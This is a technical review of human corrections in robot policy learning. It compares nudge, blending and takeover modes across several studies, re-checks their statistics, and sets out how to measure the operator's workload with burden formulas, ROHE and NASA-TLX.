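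Murray and colleagues compared several learners on 12 simulated tasks. The base policy had a mean success rate of 53%. Among the three methods that learned from the same kind of corrections, a residual policy reached 64%, LoRA 68% and FlowDAgger 78%. Full fine-tuning on demonstrations reached 71%. The residual policy did better than FlowDAgger on a door-lock task, where a small, consistent adjustment was enough.

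On real robots, FlowDAgger was compared only with full fine-tuning on demonstrations. With 5 to 20 correction episodes, it did better on six of eight tasks, equally well at pushing a button and slightly worse at stacking Jenga blocks. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, where ten correction episodes raised success from 13% to 80%, compared with 63% for fine-tuning. Training needs about 8 GB of graphics memory, no more than running the policy does.

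UniSteer adds reinforcement learning, so the noise network learns first from the converted corrections and then from reward. On four real tasks, including inserting a square part and folding a towel, average success rose from 20% to 90% after an average of 66 minutes. Training on reward alone reached 55%, and DAgger with human corrections reached 60%. This version of DAgger trained only on trajectories that a human had controlled from start to finish, so the gap between it and UniSteer may not be due only to working with noise.

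The order of the two stages made a difference. Lu and colleagues tested it on two of the tasks, with 20 attempts per task and schedule:

| Training schedule | Average success |
|---|---|
| Corrections, then reward | 95% |
| Corrections only | 82.5% |
| Reward, then corrections | 80% |
| Reward only | 60% |

Training the robot on corrections before training it on reward gives it enough early successes for the reward to be informative. The reverse order may overwrite what it has learned from reward.

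Lu and colleagues also prove that, under a smoothness condition on the velocity, every possible action can be produced from some starting noise. Murray and colleagues warn that the method can't produce behaviour far outside the policy's repertoire. These claims can both be true, because the noise needed for an unfamiliar action may be unlike the noise used in training, and a small network may be unable to predict it reliably. Murray and colleagues suggest collecting more data or changing the policy's weights if an operator keeps correcting toward a motion the policy has never learned.

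## Which corrections train better policies: direct comparisons

A fair comparison of correction modes starts from one base policy, collects a similar amount of data in each mode, trains on each dataset in the same way, and tests the resulting policies with no operator present. CR-DAgger, HandITL and BlenDAgger each report a comparison close to this, with full takeovers as the baseline. In all three, policies trained on the milder corrections did better overall. But the experiments are small, and the correction mode wasn't always the only difference that could explain the results.

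### Three experiments

Xu and colleagues compared nudges with both takeovers and fresh demonstrations. For the fresh demonstrations, the operator watched the policy to see which starting positions made it fail, then demonstrated the task from similar positions. On the book-flipping task, each method supplied 50 episodes. The tests used one or two books, close to the shelf edge or far from it, and included some books the robot had not handled before. The second task was to thread a thin belt over a small pulley, pull it onto a larger one and turn it tight.

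The base policy in the HandITL experiment had trained on 20 hours of demonstrations of three tasks: unscrewing an assembly with an electric drill, unscrewing one by hand, and picking up and placing small parts. Li and colleagues then recorded one hour of nudged runs, one hour of runs with takeovers and one hour of new demonstrations. They mixed each hour with the original data in the same ratio and fine-tuned the base policy separately on each mixture with identical settings. To measure the effect of extra training alone, they trained another policy for the same number of extra steps on only the original data.

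Smith and colleagues compared blended control with HG-DAgger over five rounds on two real tasks and three simulated ones. In one real task, the robot opens a cupboard, puts a can inside and closes the door. In the other, it scoops almonds into a bag, and it succeeds only if it delivers more than five and spills none. After each round, the researchers retrained from the base policy, drawing half of the training examples from the human interventions.

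| | CR-DAgger | HandITL | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder mode | Nudge, by pushing on the arm | Nudge, by moving the wrist | Adaptive blend |
| Data per mode and task | 50 episodes (books) | 1 hour over all tasks | 75 real or 50 simulated episodes |
| Main learner | Force-aware residual policy | Fine-tuning the whole policy | Fine-tuning with a frozen image encoder |
| Test attempts per policy and task | 20 (books), 32 (belt) | 10 | 20 real or 100 simulated |

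From the second round on, BlenDAgger's operators corrected a different policy in each mode, because each mode had produced its own policy with its own mistakes. Only the first round therefore compares two kinds of data from the same policy. The later rounds compare two complete procedures, in which an early lead can grow or disappear.

### How the trained policies did

The base policy flipped books successfully 40% of the time. After training on nudges, CR-DAgger's residual policy raised this to 100%. The same type of residual policy trained on takeovers reached 55% and sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fingers back too early.

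More conventional learning methods did poorly with the same data. Averaged over the three data sources, retraining from scratch left success on the book task at 38%, and fine-tuning on the corrections alone cut it to 10%. On the belt task, retraining raised success by 18.8 points and fine-tuning reduced it to zero. A team that plans to fine-tune its whole policy therefore can't assume that switching from takeovers to nudges will raise success by anything close to 45 points.

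The belt results are harder to interpret. The base policy succeeded in 15.6% of attempts, compared with 20% in an earlier version of the paper. Xu and colleagues put the gain from nudges at 50 points, but their abstract in the conference proceedings gives over 60 points for the books and the belt. These figures could be reconciled if the 50 points are measured from a second base policy, which also received force readings and succeeded in 43.8% of attempts. Final success on the belt would then be about 94%. The 50 could also be left over from the earlier version, where success rose from 20% to 70%. A fuller version of the paper adds cable routing and gear insertion and reports a gain of 64% across all four tasks.

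BlenDAgger's blended data produced the better policy in every round on both real tasks. After five rounds, blending had a success rate of 50% on the almond task, against 15% for takeovers, and 70% on the cupboard task, against 40%. The gaps were smaller in simulation, at 27% against 19% for making coffee and 12% against 5% for thawing food in a microwave. On a simple pick-and-place task, both modes levelled off near 90%, although blending reached 85% with a third fewer correction episodes.

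On the coffee task, blending was at 27% after three rounds and takeovers were at 5%. By the end, the takeover policy had made up most of the difference, so a team that stopped after three rounds would have thought much more highly of blending.

In the HandITL experiment, policies earned partial credit for each completed stage of a task. Adding old or new demonstrations improved the policies only slightly and inconsistently, while both kinds of correction improved them more. The corrected policies outperformed those trained on demonstrations by 19% on average. Li and colleagues report that nudged data "generally" did best, so one of the three tasks may be an exception.

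### How much of this could be luck

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check differences between small numbers of successes. On the almonds, the two policies together succeeded in 13 of 40 attempts, 10 with blending and 3 with takeovers. If the policies were equally good, 13 successes would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 4% of the time (p = 0.04).

| Task | Milder mode | Takeovers | Attempts per policy | p |
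|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book flipping, nudges | 100% | 55% | 20 | 0.001 |
| Almond scooping, blend | 50% | 15% | 20 | 0.04 |
| Cupboard, blend | 70% | 40% | 20 | 0.11 |
| Coffee, blend | 27% | 19% | 100 | 0.24 |
| Microwave, blend | 12% | 5% | 100 | 0.13 |

The book result is very unlikely to be due to chance in the test attempts. The almond result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the cupboard result is not significant, despite a 30-point gap. With 20 attempts per policy, a significance test will often miss a real difference of that size. To detect a difference between true success rates of 70% and 40% four times out of five, a team would need between 40 and 50 attempts per policy.

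Pooling the tasks strengthens the evidence for blending. Over the two real tasks, policies trained on blended corrections succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts and those trained on takeovers in 11 (p = 0.006). Neither difference in simulation is significant by itself, but both also favor blending.

These calculations treat each trained policy as fixed, so they account for chance in its test attempts but not in training or data collection. An operator might have performed unusually well with one interface, or the robot might have made more instructive mistakes in one mode. The coffee experiment gives some idea of how much chance in training matters, since the standard deviation across its three training runs was 4 percentage points, half the final gap of 8 points. The five rounds are not independent confirmations, because each round reuses the corrections from earlier ones.

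For HandITL, the uncertainty depends on how much the scores vary between attempts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is a guess but not an extreme one. With ten attempts per policy, the difference between two policies on one task would have to exceed about 0.23 to be statistically significant. A test of this size could easily miss a modest advantage for nudges over takeovers.

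### What differed besides the mode

The most important complication in CR-DAgger is that the improvement from 40% to 100% needed force sensing and control as well as nudges. Without force readings or force commands, the same residual policy got the book to the last stage in 70% of attempts but left it standing in only 35%, slightly less often than the base policy. To finish the task, the robot has to press the book firmly against the wall of the shelf, and a position command alone doesn't specify how firmly.

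On the belt task, adding force readings to the base policy's inputs raised its success rate from 15.6% to 43.8% without any corrections. A team that has a force sensor but hasn't yet collected corrections should probably try this first.

The 45-point gap between nudges and takeovers is a cleaner result, because both policies used force. But the learner may still suit nudges better, because a nudge supplies the small difference that a residual policy has to learn. An operator who takes over may follow a different path at a different speed, so the differences can become large and erratic even when each movement is sensible. The noisy motions of the takeover-trained policy fit this explanation. It would be useful to test the same takeovers with a learner that copies complete actions and keeps enough of the original demonstrations to stay stable.

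The takeovers also ran on hardware that Xu and colleagues designed for nudging. Both modes used the same handle, so neither had a better device. The operator's hand was already on the robot, so there was no mismatch in pose to resolve. But the arm's stiffness dropped abruptly to zero when the operator took over, and the team suspected that this would leave a break in the training data. A takeover system with a carefully designed handover might have produced better data.

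HandITL is fairer to takeovers in this respect, because both of its modes use the relative finger mapping that almost eliminates the jump at the switch. Its weakness is that Li and colleagues count the whole run as data, including the stretches when the policy works alone, so an hour of nudged runs and an hour of runs with takeovers may contain quite different amounts of correction.

BlenDAgger's expert operators were two of the paper's authors, who knew which mode they were using and which one they had designed. This is common in robotics, where skilled operators are scarce, but it can lead to unintentional bias. An operator who believes in blending may wait a little longer to take over when using the rival method, or be more patient in finishing a difficult correction when using their own.

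Smith and colleagues offer two arguments against this worry. The first is that every version of their arbitration function did better than takeovers. After three rounds on the coffee task, the full function reached 27%, the fixed half-and-half blend 15%, the other simplified versions between 11% and 23%, and takeovers 5%. The benefit of blending therefore probably doesn't depend on operators having learned the quirks of one function. The results also suggest that the exact function affects the trained policy less than it affects how quickly the operator gains control. They don't rule out a bias in favour of blending in general.

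The second argument is that the operators intervened about as much in both modes, so the difference must come from the blending itself. The data only partly support this. The team used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The value for the number of intervention steps was 0.57, and those for the timing of interventions were also inconclusive. Only the total size of the operators' inputs, at 0.28, gave evidence that the modes were alike. The operators may therefore have intervened at different moments in the two modes, and the experiment was too small to tell.

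The quality of the base policy also matters. In the book and belt tasks, the typical failures were small errors in an otherwise sensible plan, such as the fingers going in slightly too high or the belt missing its slot. HandITL's base policy was trained on 20 hours of demonstrations. Nudges suit such policies well, but the results shouldn't be extended to a policy that picks the wrong object or can't determine the next step. BlenDAgger is a partial exception because its base policies never completed the coffee or microwave tasks. Blending still helped there, but after five rounds the microwave policy failed 88 times out of 100.

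### Corrections from novices

Most comparisons use skilled operators, but Smith and colleagues also trained policies on corrections from 14 novices. Each novice worked on one of the two real tasks and corrected both the base policy and one that had already learned from a round of expert corrections. They corrected each policy in both modes, in an order that varied between people.

Blended data from novices improved the policy in all four cases and did better than takeover data in all but one, the second policy on the cupboard task. The difference was largest on the almond task, where training on the novices' takeovers reduced full task success to 0% for both policies, while training on their blended corrections raised it.

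In both modes, novices' data improved the policies less than experts' data did. Part of this difference may be due to the device, because on the real robot the experts used a virtual-reality controller and the novices used a SpaceMouse.

Blending dilutes the operator's input with the policy's command, which can protect the training data from clumsy corrections but also weakens good ones. This is one reason to expect blending to help novices more than experts. The results don't clearly show that pattern, but the collapse on the almond task suggests that the protection is worth having. A team that relies on inexperienced operators should at least test a policy trained on their takeovers before it replaces the old one.

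### Do milder corrections stay closer to the policy?

The three teams explain their results similarly. Suppose a policy reaches for a mug from above and comes down 6 mm too far to the right. An operator who takes over might approach from the side, because that is easier with the controller. The recording contains many good actions in states that the policy will rarely reach, since it will keep approaching from above. A nudge keeps the approach from above and moves the gripper 6 mm to the left. The resulting example covers a state that the policy will reach again, and it requires only a small change in behaviour.

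This explanation fits the theory behind DAgger, which collects labels in the states that the learner reaches by itself. Li and colleagues offer the explanation as an interpretation of why nudges had an advantage, not as a measured result.

Smith and colleagues measured how close each intervention was to the training data by comparing the robot's joint angles with those in the most similar stretch of the same length. Blended interventions were 14% closer than takeovers. The Bayes factors were 3.35 for experts and 3.10 for novices, barely above the team's threshold of 3 for evidence of a difference.

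They also counted how often the robot reached highly unfamiliar states, those further from the training data than 99% of the training states themselves. The robot reached fewer of them when novices used blending, and the evidence for this was fairly strong (a Bayes factor of 17). For experts the Bayes factor was 0.34, which is inconclusive but very close to counting as evidence of no difference. Yet the experts' data trained the better policies. If avoiding unfamiliar states were the main benefit of blending, it should have reduced them for experts too.

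The measurement also doesn't quite match the theory, which concerns the states the policy reaches by itself. It compares corrections with the training data, which contain demonstrations and, from the second round on, earlier corrections. A state can be close to the demonstrations even if the policy never reaches it by itself. A more direct check would be to record a few dozen uncorrected runs and measure how far each correction strays from them.

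In the label test on the coffee task, the policy trained only on the human part of each blended command reached 23% after three rounds, compared with 5% for takeovers. The labels came from the human in both cases, but the robot visited different states while the operators were providing them. That would support the idea that the states matter more than the labels. However, the figures after two rounds were 5% and 2%, so the evidence for this comes from a single round of training.

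Smoothness is a competing explanation. At the start and end of an intervention, the change in the executed action was 57% smaller with blending than with takeovers, and the Bayes factors left no real doubt about the difference. The team had applied the same smoothing to both modes at the start of each intervention, so the difference came from the blending. If abrupt commands harm the policy, smoother handovers should remove much of the disadvantage of takeovers. HandITL's takeovers were already smooth at the hands, and nudges still did slightly better overall, which suggests that smoothness isn't the full explanation, but the test was too small to settle the question.

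The two explanations lead to different advice. If closeness matters more, operators should make the smallest correction that works, in any mode. If smoothness matters more, they can make corrections as large as they like, provided that the robot doesn't lurch when control passes between it and the operator.

### When a large recovery teaches more

*RaC* starts from nearly the opposite idea. It requires operators to begin every takeover with a recovery, a large movement that the policy would not have made, so that the policy learns how to recover when something goes wrong.

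Corrections that stay close to the policy's usual behaviour can fail to teach it how to recover from mistakes. Suppose a robot has jammed a peg at an angle and keeps pushing. A nudge may slide the peg into the hole, and the policy then learns to align it better. But if the peg jams again for another reason, the nudged data contains no example of pulling back and starting over. Over a long task, even a policy that makes few mistakes will run into trouble, and a poor recovery can end the attempt.

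The two ideas conflict less than they appear to. A recovery is a large action, but it begins in a state where the policy got stuck on its own and ends in one the policy can handle. By the standard of DAgger's theory, the beginning of a recovery is excellent data. The closeness explanation counts against a different kind of takeover, in which the operator finishes the task along a route of their own choosing. It would make sense to judge a correction by where it starts and where it leaves the robot, as well as by how far the robot moves in between.

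With BlenDAgger, operators can make gentle adjustments or push firmly to take almost complete control, so the training data can include large recoveries as well as small corrections. BlenDAgger's better results on long tasks therefore don't show that small corrections are enough.

The takeover baselines in all three comparisons followed the usual HG-DAgger practice of letting operators step in and fix the problem as they saw fit. *RaC* found that takeovers collected this way contain few recoveries. The takeovers that lost to the milder modes might therefore have trained better policies if operators had been told to back out before fixing the problem.

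## How to measure what correcting costs the operator

Correcting a robot involves more than steering it. A correction mode can reduce one part of the operator's burden and increase another, so a single measure, such as the number of interventions, can make the wrong mode look better.

### The parts of burden

| Part | What it demands | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Attention while the robot works by itself | Time the operator had to watch; performance on a secondary task |
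| Deciding | Judging whether and when to step in | Reaction time; missed faults and needless corrections |
| Switching | Getting into control and out of it | Number of switches and seconds per switch |
| Steering | Giving commands | Number and length of interventions; share of steps corrected |
| Physical effort | Pushing, or holding up an arm | Force or input magnitude over time; heart rate |
| Fatigue and frustration | Carrying on when tired or annoyed | Questionnaires; reactions that slow during a session |

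Steering is the easiest part to measure, because the log already contains it. For takeovers, the software counts the steps in which the human had control. For nudges and blends, it counts the steps in which the operator's input exceeded the dead band.

Deciding is harder to measure, because the log records when the operator acted but not when the trouble began. Experimenters can stage a fault at a known moment, for example by adding a 6 mm error to the policy's command, and time how long the operator takes to make the first corrective input. This reaction time includes noticing the fault and choosing to act. An operator who notices the error at once but waits to see whether the policy recovers can have the same reaction time as one who notices it late.

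On a compliant arm, force multiplied by time gives a rough measure of physical effort. Pushing with 10 N for three seconds and pushing with 30 N for one second both give 30 newton-seconds, but the second feels much harder, so the peak force belongs in the results too. Other devices need other measures, and these can miss part of the effort. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019) had 54 people control real robot arms by moving a smartphone, and estimated exertion from how far the phone moved. This estimate hardly changed with practice, but it left out the phone's rotation, which increased as people became more skilled.

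A secondary task measures how much attention the robot leaves the operator for other work. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), ten people supervised three simulated robots that called for help when they needed it. Between calls, the participants played a card-matching game. They found 33.0 pairs on average with ThriftyDAgger and 17.7 with SafeDAgger, an older method that interrupted them nearly three times as often.

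A card game is a poor second task for an operator who has to watch the robot for errors, because it draws their eyes away. Pressing a foot pedal in response to occasional tones works better. If operators respond more slowly in one correction mode, that mode probably leaves them less attention to spare.

Pupil and heart measurements can add detail but are easy to misread. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also when the scene gets darker, so a headset and a desk monitor can give different readings for the same workload. Heart rate rises with physical effort as well as mental strain.

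### Formulas that charge for each switch

The usual burden formulas come from research on robots that ask for help. The supervisor does other work in the meantime, so each request means breaking off, taking control and working out what the robot is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the burden $B$ as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the expected number of switches per episode, counted in both directions, and $D$ is the expected number of actions the human takes. $L$ is the cost of one switch, in units of the time one action takes. If the supervisor takes control ten times for two actions each, the burden is $20L + 20$. Two interventions of ten actions cost only $4L + 20$.

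They also calculate a cutoff latency, the delay per switch, measured in human actions, above which LazyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger. In ten attempts at smoothing and folding a cloth with a real robot, SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, while LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 actions. The cutoff is therefore $(43-34)/(53-21)$, or about 0.28 actions. On three simulated walking and running tasks, it ranged from 0 to 7.6.

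ThriftyDAgger's formula groups the same costs by intervention:

$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

Here $C$ counts only switches to the human, $L$ covers both the switch to the human and the switch back, and $I$ is the number of actions per intervention. The two formulas agree if the user applies each symbol as defined. Someone who measures 2 seconds for a single switch and enters it as $L$ in ThriftyDAgger's formula counts only half the switching time.

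Neither formula includes the effort of watching the robots. Participants in the ThriftyDAgger study also used HG-DAgger, which required them to monitor all three robots themselves. They made 10.6 interventions with 198 actions on average, compared with 10.0 interventions and 219.5 actions under LazyDAgger. By the formula, HG-DAgger was less work than LazyDAgger unless getting in and out of control counted as more than about 36 actions. Yet participants found HG-DAgger more mentally demanding and frustrating. They steered for 533 seconds on average but had to pay attention for the full 793 seconds of the session.

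### A worked example

Suppose an operator corrects the same robot in two ten-minute sessions, using takeovers in one and nudges in the other. The policy keeps running during a nudge, so a "switch" in that session means the operator goes from watching to correcting, or back.

| | Takeover | Nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 6 | 15 |
| Length of each | 10 s | 3 s |
| Steering time | 60 s | 45 s |
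| Switches | 12 | 30 |
| Total at 0.5 s per switch | 66 s | 60 s |
| Total at 2 s per switch | 84 s | 105 s |

Nudging takes less steering time but more switches. The totals are equal when

$$60 + 12L = 45 + 30L$$

which gives $L = 15/18$, or about 0.83 seconds. Below that, nudging costs less time, and above it, takeovers do.

This calculation assumes that a switch takes the same time in both modes. Switching may well be faster with nudging, because the operator doesn't have to match the robot's pose first or judge whether the policy is ready to take back control. If a takeover switch takes 2 seconds, nudging saves the operator time overall as long as each of its switches takes less than 1.3 seconds.

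But a nudge can also create hidden work for the operator, who has to anticipate what the policy will add to the push and may need to watch for a moment after letting go to see whether the correction holds. Only measurement can show which effect is larger for a particular robot and interface.

One way to measure the time operators spend switching between watching and correcting is to have them make the same adjustment in one go and then in three parts. Suppose the single correction takes 12 seconds with two switches, and the divided one takes 18 seconds with six. The four extra switches added 6 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds each. Timing should run from the operator's decision to act until they are watching again. The test needs repeating in each mode, and the total steering needed should be about the same whether or not the correction is divided.

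In both sessions of the example, the operator also had to watch for the full ten minutes, so the 21-second difference in correcting time, at 2 seconds per switch, doesn't free any time for other work. It may still matter for fatigue.

### Return on human effort

A mode that costs more time can still be worthwhile if it gets more out of the robots. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure called return on human effort (ROHE) for $M$ people supervising $N$ robots:

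$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1+H}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward earned by all the robots at step $t$, and $H$ is the total time people spend helping them. In their experiments, each successful task earned a reward of 1.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it makes scores in short studies depend on the unit of time. Suppose one mode gives 10 successes for 60 seconds of help and another gives 8 for 45 seconds. In seconds, the scores are 10/61 and 8/46, so the second mode scores higher. In minutes, they are 10/2 and 8/1.75, so the first scores higher. The effect is negligible when the help totals hours, but in a short study it is safer to leave out the 1.

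Hoque and colleagues also assume that people always know what every robot is doing and can move between robots without delay. Under these assumptions, the operator's burden excludes watching the robots and switching between them. A comparison of correction modes should include both.

When corrections train a policy, the benefit to measure is how much the policy improves. Suppose ten sessions like those in the example raise the success rate from 40% to 60% with takeovers and to 70% with nudges. At 2 seconds per switch, the corrections took 14 minutes with takeovers and 17.5 with nudges. The success rate therefore rose by 1.4 percentage points per minute of correction with takeovers and 1.7 with nudges, so nudging was more efficient even though each session required more correction time. Counting all 100 minutes of watching, the gains were 0.2 and 0.3 points per minute.

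These ratios depend on when the team stops, because the last few percentage points of success rate are often the hardest to gain. The operator time needed to reach a fixed success rate is a useful second figure.

### NASA-TLX

NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the most common questionnaire for workload. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA in the 1980s. Operators rate six things:

| Scale | What the operator rates |
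|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt |
| Performance | How well they think they did, from good to bad |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt |

In the original procedure, operators also compare the scales in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was chosen, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings. The simpler version, raw TLX, leaves out the comparisons and averages the six ratings without weights.

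Suppose an operator rates mental demand 70, physical demand 20, temporal demand 30, performance 40, effort 60 and frustration 50. The raw score is 270/6, or 45. If the weights in the same order are 5, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 3, the weighted score is 850/15, or about 57.

If the operator pushes on a stiff arm and rates physical demand 80 instead of 20, the raw score rises to 55, but the weighted score stays at 57 because physical demand has a weight of zero. A weighted score can therefore hide the difference in physical effort that a comparison of nudging interfaces is meant to measure. If operators choose new weights for each mode, a change in the score may come from the weights instead of the ratings.

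*Weight Watchers* (2021), by Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, also criticises the original weighting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that some studies found the weights redundant because weighted and raw scores were closely correlated, and cites a suggestion that a single rating of overall workload could be enough. However, NASA's original manual reports that scores based on the six scales varied much less between raters than single ratings did, which is a reason to keep all six. For correction modes, the separate ratings are also the only way to tell whether a high score comes from concentration, pushing or annoyance.

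Frustration needs to be reported separately from performance. In *Breaking Down the Barriers*, Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) studied 74 people teleoperating robot arms and found no link between the two, so a high success rate doesn't show that operators were comfortable.

They also describe how some robotics studies add up the questionnaire's scales, some analyse each one and some report only a few. Mandlekar and colleagues reported a total of 53.9 for one task, from six 21-point scales. That equals about 45 out of 100 if the ratings ran from 0 to 20, but about 40 if they ran from 1 to 21. Publishing the six averages and the scale's endpoints avoids this confusion.

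A more basic limit of the questionnaire is that a rating after five minutes can't show how an operator will feel after an hour of holding up an arm or waiting for rare errors. The rating also combines watching, switching and steering in one impression. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes the questionnaire as a tool for rating a task during the work or immediately afterwards. In a long session, operators could fill it in every 15 or 20 minutes to show whether the burden grows.

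### Questions about taking over

Mosaferchi, Mortezapour and colleagues (2025), in *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs*, developed a questionnaire for cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. It has 19 statements in eight groups, and drivers rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Seven statements cover the takeover:

- Taking back manual control caused physical discomfort.
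- Repeated requests to take control, especially in simple situations, were a constant mental load.
- The driver took back control as required without mental strain.
- Bad weather, poor light or a complex road increased the load, both during automated driving and at the takeover.
- Having enough time to take over reduced the load.
- The emergency stop button gave a sense of control and safety, and reduced the load.
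- The request caused a significant load because the driver wasn't sufficiently aware of the situation.

These statements separate problems that a single workload score would combine. A rushed operator needs an earlier warning, while one who doesn't understand the situation may need a better view of the robot's plan. But several statements are written for machines that request help, which HG-DAgger doesn't do. None covers handing control back, so anyone adapting the list to robots would need to add that and test the new version.

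Mosaferchi and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 25 students, who each spent 15 minutes in a driving simulator. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.86 for all 19 statements. If the seven takeover statements are about as closely related as the rest, alpha for those seven alone would be only about 0.7. The total score correlated with NASA-TLX at 0.6, so the two questionnaires overlap but aren't interchangeable.

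The scoring also needs care. The paper marks the statements that describe strain for reverse scoring, which would make a high total mean a low workload, yet it interprets high totals as high workload. It converts the average takeover score of 3.2 to about 45 out of 100 by dividing by 7, but the scale starts at 1, so the equivalent is about 37.

### Running a comparison

1. **Use the same faults.** Freeze the base policy and stage the same errors in every mode. Include small offsets, which suit nudges, and wrong plans, which suit takeovers. Vary the timing, and add runs without a fault to catch needless corrections.
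2. **Let people practise.** The participants in Mandlekar and colleagues' study kept getting faster as they repeated the tasks, so a five-minute tutorial isn't enough. Practice should continue in each mode until completion times level off.
3. **Balance the order.** Half the operators start with takeovers and half with nudges. A coin toss for each person isn't reliable in a small study. With ten people, it gives an even split only about a quarter of the time.
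4. **Count the watching time.** Record every period in which the operator had to be ready to act. Give the same secondary task in each mode, and measure performance on that task alone for comparison.
5. **Ask immediately after each mode.** In the ThriftyDAgger study, participants rated all four methods after finishing the last one, so they had to remember the earlier ones.
6. **Check the questionnaire.** According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original work on NASA-TLX reported no reliability coefficient. Have some operators repeat a mode. If their scores differ by ten points between repeats, a five-point gap between modes means little.
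7. **Separate novices from experts.** Report their results separately, and use the same device for both groups. Otherwise, an apparent effect of experience may come from the controls.
8. **Measure the return.** Collect another set of corrections while the policy makes its own mistakes, because corrections of artificial faults may not teach it anything useful. Record the burden again, train a policy on each mode's data and report the improvement per minute of operator time.

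In a small comparison reported in *Towards Intuitive HMI for UAV Control*, Zorić, Vasiljević and colleagues (2022) had 12 people fly a simulated drone through a maze with a joystick and with arm movements. Half used the joystick first. They filled in the raw TLX after each run, and all 12 reported a higher workload with arm movements. If the two methods were equally demanding, the chance of all 12 agreeing, in either direction, would be 1 in 2,048. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to three would be about 15%.

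Ten of the 12 were also faster with the joystick, which Zorić and colleagues attribute partly to people's familiarity with such controllers. Familiarity can also bias a study of correction modes if one mode uses a familiar gamepad and another an unfamiliar handle. More practice reduces the familiar device's advantage but may not remove it.

### Common errors

Comparing raw intervention counts across modes is probably the most common mistake. Fifteen short nudges aren't necessarily more work than six takeovers, and the count itself depends on what is defined as one nudge. Suppose the software in the worked example treats pushes less than a second apart as one nudge, which reduces the 15 nudges to nine. At 2 seconds per switch, the nudging total falls from 105 seconds to between 81 and 87, depending on the length of the gaps between merged pushes. The clear advantage for takeovers disappears,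 although the operator did the same thing. Researchers should therefore fix the rule for merging inputs before the study.

Counting robot steps instead of seconds can miss the time operators spend thinking. In the ThriftyDAgger study, an action took about 2.7 seconds with HG-DAgger and 2.0 with ThriftyDAgger. Part of that difference came from the HG-DAgger interface, which was slower because it had to display all three robots.

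Averages that leave out failed attempts can make a mode look easier than it was. In a separate training experiment in the same paper, SafeDAgger averaged 3.9 interventions per successful attempt, but 4.6 over all 73 attempts, 25 of which failed. Hoque and colleagues had a good reason to give the first figure, since failed attempts run until the time limit and inflate the counts. But the operator worked during those attempts too, so a report on the operator's burden should include both figures.

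Finally, the number of interventions may fall because tired operators let more errors pass, even if the policy isn't improving. Staging the same few faults at the start and end of a session can show whether an operator misses more of them when tired.

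## What each correction mode has been found to cost operators

Smith and colleagues compared how much effort operators made when blending and when taking over, using the same 14 novices whose corrections they trained policies on. They left out a fifteenth person, who gave themselves the top rating for both kinds of robotics experience. The 14 rated their experience of controlling a robot arm at 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5. The novices practised twice in each mode, then completed four sets of five trials and filled in a questionnaire after every set.

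### Blending against takeovers

Participants finished the task faster with blending and spent fewer steps intervening, but most of their ratings were inconclusive.

| Measure | Bayes factor | Chance of a difference, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Task time, successful trials | 13.32 | 93% |
| Intervention steps | 20.48 | 95% |
| Task success during collection | 0.63 | 39% |
| Workload (weighted NASA-TLX) | 0.54 | 35% |
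| "Knew when to correct" | 0.43 | 30% |
| "Willing to intervene" | 0.60 | 38% |
| "Robot helped me correct" | 0.63 | 39% |
| Perceived smoothness | 0.26 | 21% |

A Bayes factor of 13.32 means the data are about 13 times more likely if the mode makes a difference than if it doesn't. The last column converts this into the probability that the mode makes a difference, starting from even odds. Here the odds become 13.32 to 1, which is a probability of 93%.

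For workload, the factor of 0.54 means that the data are 1.9 times more likely if blending and takeovers are equally demanding than if they differ, which is weak evidence. Someone who initially thought a real difference was 50% likely would still put the chance at about one in three, so it would be wrong to report that the two modes are equally demanding. A larger study could find that either mode is more demanding.

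Perceived smoothness is the only rating with evidence of no difference between the modes, although the robot's commands changed less abruptly with blending. Perhaps the jolts at a takeover were too brief to affect how people rated five whole trials. The rating of the robot's help is not very reliable, because participants' answers to the three questions that make it up didn't agree well with one another.

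The task times exclude failed trials, and the study's results were inconclusive on whether one mode led to more failures. An operator's total time, including failed trials, could therefore differ from what the first row suggests.

For the two expert demonstrators, blending cut collection time by 5.9%, or about three and a half minutes per hour. The Bayes factor was 70.8, much higher than for the novices' times, which is strong evidence that a difference exists but doesn't show that the difference is large. Smith and colleagues count the shorter collection time as lower effort, but they found no reliable difference in the experts' intervention steps, which reflect how much they steered.

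### Counting directional corrections

The evidence for directional advice comes mainly from counting corrections. Jin and colleagues asked 17 volunteers from an engineering college to use a keyboard to teach a simulated arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. With each robot, the volunteers played five rounds with directional corrections and five with corrections that also had a size, without knowing which method was running. A round counted as failed if the robot still couldn't do the task after 20 corrections for the arm or 15 for the quadrotor.

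| | Arm, direction only | Arm, with size | Quadrotor, direction only | Quadrotor, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 98% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per success | 3.66 | 11.21 | 3.27 | 12.20 |
| Early failed rounds | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

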